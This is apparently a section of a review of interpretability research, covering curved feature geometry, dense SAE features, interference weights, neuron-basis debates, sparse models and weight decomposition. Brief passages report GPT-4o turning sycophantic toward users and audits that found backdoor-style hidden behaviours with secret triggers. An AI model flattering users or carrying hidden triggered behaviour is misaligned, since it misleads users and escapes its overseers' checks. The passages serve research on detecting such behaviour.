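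If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). When the first coordinate is −0.22, the second has to be 0.97 or −0.97, so the two don't vary independently and aren't separate concepts. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are independent or that never occur together.

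An SAE can still reconstruct the circle, but the sparsity penalty in training favours using many narrow features around it. Feature activations can't be negative, so an SAE that used the two axes would need four features, pointing right, left, up and down. Representing Wednesday would then take two active features, "left" at 0.22 and "up" at 0.97, for a total activation of 1.19. A single feature pointing straight at Wednesday would need an activation of only 1.

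Reading these features one at a time gives a list of days but doesn't show that Tuesday is close to Monday and far from Friday. The list also hides operations that are simple on a circle. Adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. Describing this with features takes seven rules, one for each starting day (Monday to Wednesday, Tuesday to Thursday and so on), and covering every interval from one to seven days takes 49. An attribution graph for one prompt would show one of these 49 rules.

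Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore use the circle to identify the starting day, but this doesn't show that they add days by rotating it.

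Engels and colleagues found that, on the circle of days, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support for it. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

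They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. A sentence that was uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the two days, not to a point between them on the circle.

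Using one feature per weekday represents the values fairly accurately but leaves out how they are arranged. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already discrete, so a concept like colour may behave differently.

### How a model knows when a line is full

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of a curved representation, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many texts, such as old emails and source code, have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that continues them has to predict where each line ends. This is hard because the model receives text as tokens, without information about how many characters each token contains. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well.

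In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters in the line so far. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The ten features lie along this curve, and mixing neighbouring features approximates all 150 points well.

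The curve bends through several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making any vector much longer than the others. A straight line would be simpler, but it would have to be very long to keep 150 counts clearly apart, and normalization rescales long vectors.

**Comparing two positions.** The model represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve, at the newline tokens. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two. A simplified version with circles shows how. Put the current count $i$ at the angle $\omega i$ and the line width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$, where $\omega$ is small enough that the counts don't go all the way round. If the head's QK circuit rotates the count by a further $\omega\varepsilon$, the attention score is proportional to

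$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which is largest when $k - i = \varepsilon$. A head with $\varepsilon = 8$ attends most strongly to the newline when eight characters are left, whether the lines are 50 or 120 characters wide.

This wouldn't work if each quantity were a single number, because the score would then depend on their product. For a count of 42, the product would be larger at a width of 120 (5,040) than at a width of 50 (2,100), even though the line is nearly full only at 50.

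A single boundary head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range.

**Deciding whether to break the line.** In the model's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions. If the two are plotted as axes, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary of this kind ranked a place with a line break above one without 91% of the time.

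To test the account, the researchers removed the six dimensions of the counting curve from an early layer, and the model got much worse at predicting newlines but not at predicting other tokens. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

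They also used the mechanism to find text that would disrupt it. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in lists of code changes they attend to the marker "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs mostly came from code and tended to draw the heads' attention away.

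### What each view explained

The features and the curves describe the same activations, but they explained different things.

| Step | What the features showed | What the geometry added |
|---|---|---|
| Counting characters | Ten features for overlapping ranges | One curve, which several attention heads build together |
| Noticing the end of the line | Features for count and width activate features for "characters left" | Heads rotate one curve onto the other, with different offsets |
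| Choosing a word or a newline | "Say aluminum" and "end of line" features activate "predict newline" | The two lengths are perpendicular, so a flat boundary separates the cases |
| Predicting the next word | Features such as "say aluminum" | Nothing |

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the behaviour using only probes and interventions. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They needed the features in the attribution graph to learn that the count and the line width were separate, and where to find each. But they also had dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could only tell them apart by testing them on text with known line lengths.

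The geometry made the account much shorter. It replaced many separate interactions between features with one rotation and explained why the model needs several boundary heads. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of the feature view a "complexity tax". Avoiding that complexity took a lot of work, though, and depended on knowing the right quantity and calculating it for every token. They also did not explain some parts of the behaviour, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

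*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping test on open models. It also finds SAE features that are active over a range of positions, but their automatic labels often don't describe their role in counting. A researcher who relied on the labels could overlook the curve.

### Looking for curves nobody has thought of

Researchers can only calculate the true values of quantities they have already thought of, so recent work tries to find curves from the features themselves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied how SAEs represent known structures in Llama-3.1-8B, including colours, temperatures and years. An SAE could represent a structure with a few features that together span it, or with many narrow features that each cover a small piece. The paper found a mixture of the two, with overlapping features and more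 of them than necessary.

To find groups of features that belong to the same structure, Engels and colleagues had relied on similar decoder vectors. This can fail, because features for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

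$$\log p(s) = c + \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

Here the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $b_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. The coupling $K_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. A negative coupling can be a sign that two features are values of the same variable. For example, features for Monday and Tuesday exclude each other because a text that has just mentioned Monday has not just mentioned Tuesday.

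The method recovered the structures for temperature, colour and political bias without prior information about them. It also found a new one that seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. However, Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution". The comparison with other ways of grouping features used only three known structures and three features from each. Many features also respond to several things at once, which makes the couplings less clear.

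*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into many local regions, each with its own few directions of variation, instead of using a single dictionary for the whole model.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

SAEs are supposed to learn features that are rarely active, but some of their features are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Researchers suspected that these dense features were a side effect of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The dense signal is therefore in the model's activations.

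Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, probably because a feature can't have a negative activation. If a quantity in the model runs from −1 to 1, the SAE has to split it into two features, one for the positive half and one for the negative half, and one of the two is active nearly all the time. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that the SAE's training objective can produce such pairs.

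Some dense features have a clear function. Several track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which a model can use at every token. One pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about its next token. Others, in the last layers, promote tokens that begin with a particular letter.

Another group of features is harder to label because their meaning seems to change from text to text. In one text, a pair of features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs, a language model judged which of the two topics each continuation matched. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was unsure in 2 to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when given examples from other texts. If these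 features mark "the current topic", no fixed label can describe them.

### Connections that serve no purpose

The weight between two features is the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could find the model's circuits from the weights alone, without drawing a graph for each prompt. Superposition makes this much harder. Features that share a limited number of dimensions overlap, which creates connections between them that serve no function in the model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights.

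In a minimal example, a network has to pass on three features, each to itself, through only two dimensions. The best it can do is to space their directions 120 degrees apart. The weights it wants and the weights it gets are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1&-0.5&-0.5\\ -0.5&1&-0.5\\ -0.5&-0.5&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every −0.5 is an interference weight. If only the first feature is active, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the interference by setting the negative outputs to zero. If the first two features are both active, each has an output of 0.5 instead of 1. The network can tolerate this error if it is rare, but someone reading the weights would conclude that the features are meant to suppress one another.

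Here the useful weights are easy to recognize because they are larger. In a more complicated toy model, Olah and colleagues found that useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, so discarding the small ones doesn't solve the problem. They say they drew attribution graphs one prompt at a time mainly to avoid interference weights. A graph includes only features active on its prompt, which leaves out most meaningless connections. They think it is probably safe to ignore interference weights when checking whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced.

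In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured these weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million weights in total.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

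Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's prediction error rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight that adds $a$ to the logit of a single token with probability $p$, the effectiveness on one prompt is about

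$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3. Their effectiveness scores are 0.0002 and 0.026, so the smaller weight is about 130 times as effective. Similarly, "utions" is so unlikely after "IN" that the large weight towards it hardly matters. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place.

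Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and many others did almost nothing. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction error by 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

Yet 15% of 331 million weights is about 50 million, far more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but even that is about 8 million weights. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight took too much computation even in this tiny model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs.

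### Curved, dense or only unexplained

The counting curve is a strong case because the researchers knew the true count and could change the model's behaviour by moving along the curve. A shape in a plot is much weaker evidence. GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. A good linear fit can also mislead, since a linear probe predicted the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an $R^2$ of 0.985 even though the representation is curved.

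Researchers also don't know how common such structures are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features and found few they could interpret besides those for days, months and years. They couldn't tell whether few others exist, whether the others need more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

The number of features that cover a structure is weak evidence of its shape, because it can depend on the size of the dictionary. Dorrell shows that an extremely wide dictionary would keep dividing the data until every distinct direction had its own feature. In practice, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve into similar ranges.

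The retraining test shows that the signal in dense features is real, but Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of these features. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of ordinary sparse features.

Turner and colleagues described the one-layer model, with its 50 million weights, in terms of individual tokens. A different choice of units might need far fewer weights, so the number of weights doesn't show that the model's computation is inherently complicated. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one. Encoding that any token in the first group can precede any in the second takes a million weights between individual tokens, but only one between the two groups.

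## Would other building blocks make models easier to explain?

Some of the limits described so far, including reconstruction error, feature splitting and absorption, come largely from how researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder rather than from the model being explained. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford University's website, one common complaint is that this training relies more on intuition than on systematic method.

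Researchers could avoid these errors by describing a model in terms of parts it already has, most obviously its neurons, which dictionaries were meant to replace. Other approaches are to train new models whose neurons are easier to read, or to divide a model's weights into simpler pieces.

### The argument that neurons are already readable

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that they misread the evidence. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in models being readable.

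Cammarata's argument starts with InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and superposition became the leading explanation. Cammarata thinks the real cause was an outdated architecture that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

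He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main way to save space, the smaller networks should instead have mixed more unrelated concepts.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to recover it from that combination of neurons, and he found none that did. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

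The rest is mostly a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

The last step extends the argument to language models. Many of them use gated MLPs, in which a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them:

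$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}^{\top}x)\,(w_{\text{in}}^{\top}x).$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The neuron's activation $a$ is the gate's output multiplied by the second sum, and the neuron adds $a$ times a fixed output vector to the stream. If the gate's output is 2 and the second sum is 3, the activation is 6. If the second sum is −3, the activation is −6 and the neuron adds the opposite vector. The two signs can have different meanings, so Cammarata counts them separately, as two "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

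The retraining experiment is good evidence that InceptionV1 didn't need superposition, but it is weak evidence about language models, which have to represent far more concepts. The argument about language models relies on the audit. Cammarata says the audit's figures depend on how many weak activations he counts and what he treats as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these responses could count as one job or several.

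Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and standards, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons themselves have changed.

### What Goodfire measured

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All five authors, including Cammarata, are at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

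The researchers first checked whether the model depends on all its active neurons. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%, so most of the neurons active on a token matter little for the model's predictions, at least on average.

They then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. For this part, they used random directions as a baseline, which guards against finding patterns in units that have no special role. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

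AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this an easy test. A random passage is rarely about Colorado, so even a vague label such as "US states" would distinguish most passages that activate the neuron from those that don't. Using passages about Utah instead would make the test much stricter.

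Predictions that are 95% accurate can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are right 95% of the time whether it fires or not. In 100,000 passages, they would flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate it.

Two other tests are harder to pass with a vague label. In one, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron, although the test covered only strong activations. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons,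 though other things may activate them too.

### More neurons in larger models

Removing 92.2% of the neurons still leaves a large number to explain, and the paper's figure excludes part of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, a small MLP that processes every token, intact. Counting its neurons, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together by strength, the model needs the top 12% to stay within the same rise in error.

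inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need at that limit. In each of the four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
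| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has only about 235 active features per token. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transcoder leaves much of the model's computation unexplained, while the neurons here have to preserve nearly all of the model's predictions. Still, even if all 286,000 of those neurons had perfect labels, nobody could read all the labels for a single token.

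The router may also make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only texts about American places, a neuron that responds to place names in general may seem to be about Colorado. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

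### Circuits built from neurons

A particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons than a whole prediction does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They work at the research lab Transluce and at Stanford, so their work is independent of Goodfire's. Transluce first reported it in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay.

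Earlier studies found that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues argue that those studies should have measured the activations of the MLP's neurons instead of its output vector. A single active neuron can change thousands of numbers in the output vector, so its contribution looks like thousands of small ones. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

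Their main test was subject-verb agreement, for example whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the difference between the two logits, using 300 pairs of sentences for each type of sentence, and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. In 40 new pairs, they set all other neurons to their average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}.$$

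Here $m$ is the average logit difference, and "none" means that every neuron has its average activation. For example, if the logit difference favours the right verb by 5 in the full model, 4.8 with the circuit alone and 1 with every neuron averaged, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the ratio close to zero.

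Roughly 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, about as few as with SAE features. This also required a better way to rank the neurons. The usual method estimates each neuron's effect from several runs, 10 in this case. The replacement, RelP, needs only one run because it freezes attention patterns, normalization and gates at their recorded values, much as circuit tracing does.

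A second test repeated the task of naming the capital of a city's state. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. This agrees with the Dallas experiment without using a transcoder, so the intermediate step is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

These circuits need no extra training and have no error nodes for the MLPs, since the neurons are the model's actual parts. But the ranking freezes attention, so, like an attribution graph, it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs but didn't test the best cross-layer transcoders on this benchmark, so their results don't show that neurons match those transcoders.

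### What a neuron writes

Two posts by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, written in Anthropic's Fellows programme, look at what neurons contribute to the output. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in questions about both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron raises the probability of "John" in both cases. Its automatic description doesn't mention this effect.

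Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

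The 1% figure is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and a different concept in another without ever contributing both at once. A researcher tracing a particular answer cares most about what the neuron contributes on that prompt, but the neuron's other uses can cause false alarms in a monitor that has to recognise a topic whenever it comes up.

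In the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested such uses by choosing neurons without labelled examples, using either an AI agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had seen a similar pattern with SAE features, so replacing those features with neurons doesn't remove the advantage of training a detector for a specific concept.

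Neurons did better at steering, where they worked about as well as trained methods. They are also convenient for comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, because each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Shone and Dunlap used this to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, such as a response to a secret trigger. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

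### Readable parts and complex behaviour

Cammarata's essay drew strong criticism, which *MIT Technology Review* reported and *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarizes. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic view of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

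Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly right. A label for each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them together produce a proof or a decision to deceive, just as someone may understand nearly every line of a large program without knowing why it crashes. The published neuron circuits cover grammar, capitals and single facts, which are much the same kind of behaviour that attribution graphs already explain. Cammarata accepts that his findings aren't a full solution and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

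Potts (2025) raised a more practical objection before the neuron essays were written. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he wrote that he couldn't point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing circuits or neurons. The audits by Shone and Dunlap come closer to what Potts wants, but in most of them researchers had planted the hidden behaviour.

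Another concern is the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation proves its worth in unfamiliar situations, and should predict more than someone could by simply reading the prompt. The post suggests testing neurons on:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish and tokens known to cause strange behaviour
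- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasize in training
- attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The disguised request that Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace belongs to the last group. Using neurons would at least replace the error nodes in that graph with real parts of the model. But nobody seems to have tested whether descriptions based on ordinary text would fit those neurons.

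*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also provides some direct evidence against neurons as units. It compares them with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In AlexNet, an image model from 2012, the principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet is very different from a modern language model, so this is weak evidence about the models Cammarata studied, but it suggests that the best unit may depend on the network.

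More people can now inspect neurons themselves. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

### Models trained to be sparse

If the neurons in ordinary models are hard to read, developers could train models in which each neuron has to specialize. The *Sparse Transformer* does this by allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time:

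$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\right).$$

This resembles a TopK SAE, but the sparse units are part of the model itself, so there is no separate dictionary and no reconstruction error. The main version has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and at most eight neurons in each layer are active on a token. The researchers trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model.

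One test of how readable the neurons are had a language model describe 100 of them from example texts, then use each description to predict whether the neuron would be active in other passages. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would give 50%. Neurons in an ordinary model with the same number of them scored 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than extra width.

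The circuits are small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of that probability. Some respond to words in the prompt, others to a character's hunger, and the rest promote "eat" or other verbs. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Of 15 other prompts, 14 needed at most 50 neurons to reproduce 95% of the model's probability, with a median of 12.

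Sparsity makes predictions somewhat worse, but extra neurons can make up for it. From 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels, the researchers estimated the prediction error as

$$L \approx 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons relative to the width of the residual stream and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the error about as much as making the MLPs 2.3 times wider lowers it. Compared with a fully dense MLP the price is higher. The main sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one that matched its predictions.

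In the same study, the researchers also trained a smaller, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. This shows that compression can produce superposition in a model trained on real sentences. But the dense MLP had to copy units that another network had already learned. A small network trained from scratch might choose broader concepts instead, as Cammarata observed in his image models.

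OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, limit connections instead of activity. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. If a neuron had five inputs instead of 1,000, for example, a person could check what each one contributes, even if many neurons were active at once. These models also have compact circuits that people can inspect. In the TinyStories model, few neurons are active but each can still connect to the whole residual stream, so the two kinds of sparsity simplify different parts of the explanation.

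Both approaches produce new models, so they can't explain the ones people already use. The sparse training of attention described earlier starts from an existing model but changes how it works. The TinyStories results come from a very small model that was trained on children's stories and uses ordinary attention. The main open question for sparse models is whether large ones can stay competitive with dense ones.

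### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and divides its weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom also work at Goodfire, take a less optimistic view of neurons than Cammarata does. They say that neurons don't always correspond to individual computations that people can interpret. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

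$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each component reads the input along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\ 1&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&-1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (2, 2), the matrix gives (4, 4). The first component produces this entire output. The second component's output depends on the difference between the two input numbers, which is zero here, so removing that component changes nothing. For the input (3, 1), the matrix gives (6, 4), and both components are needed.

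The method looks for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Removing the unneeded ones, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output intact. Testing only the removal of all of them together could miss components that cancel out. If one adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output. Training therefore searches for the removals that change the output most and adjusts the components until those removals leave it intact.

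This requirement also discourages feature splitting. If ten components for different punctuation marks each contained a full copy of a general punctuation mechanism, the weights would include that mechanism ten times, and another component would have to subtract nine copies. Removing some of the ten while keeping the subtracting component would break the output, so training would penalize this arrangement.

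Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to every layer of their 67-million-parameter model. The components were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less splitting. With standard training, the components also gave a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. The researchers traced circuits for closing brackets and choosing between pronouns such as "his" and "her". They also edited components by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions. These edits are more direct than edits made with a transcoder because the components are pieces of the model's own weights.

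The main obstacle is scale. The first method of this kind needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a version that needs less compute, but tested it only on models slightly larger than the earlier toy examples. The next step was the 67-million-parameter model, which is about 1/120 the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

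Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues is hard to use on deep models because it learns partly from changes in the final output, which may be many layers away from the weights in question. Their own method checks the output of each weight matrix directly. It also links each component to an SAE-like feature that determines when the component is active. This narrows the choice of components, since a matrix can usually be written as a sum in many ways.

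The comparison of the two methods covered one weight matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. A language model was given four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. For the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with the new method's components and 20% with the older method's, the rate expected from guessing. The older method's components also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them.

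In a separate test, Cao and colleagues joined components from several attention heads into a circuit for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They recovered known steps, including one that detects the repeated name and one that keeps the model from choosing it.

The new method scores better but drops the requirement that components withstand removal in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that including this requirement had mixed or negative effects, but it was the main reason to think the older components describe the model's real mechanism. The new components again depend on sparse features, which can split or absorb one another. For the larger models, the scores cover only one of hundreds of weight matrices.

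## How do researchers plan to reach what tracing misses?

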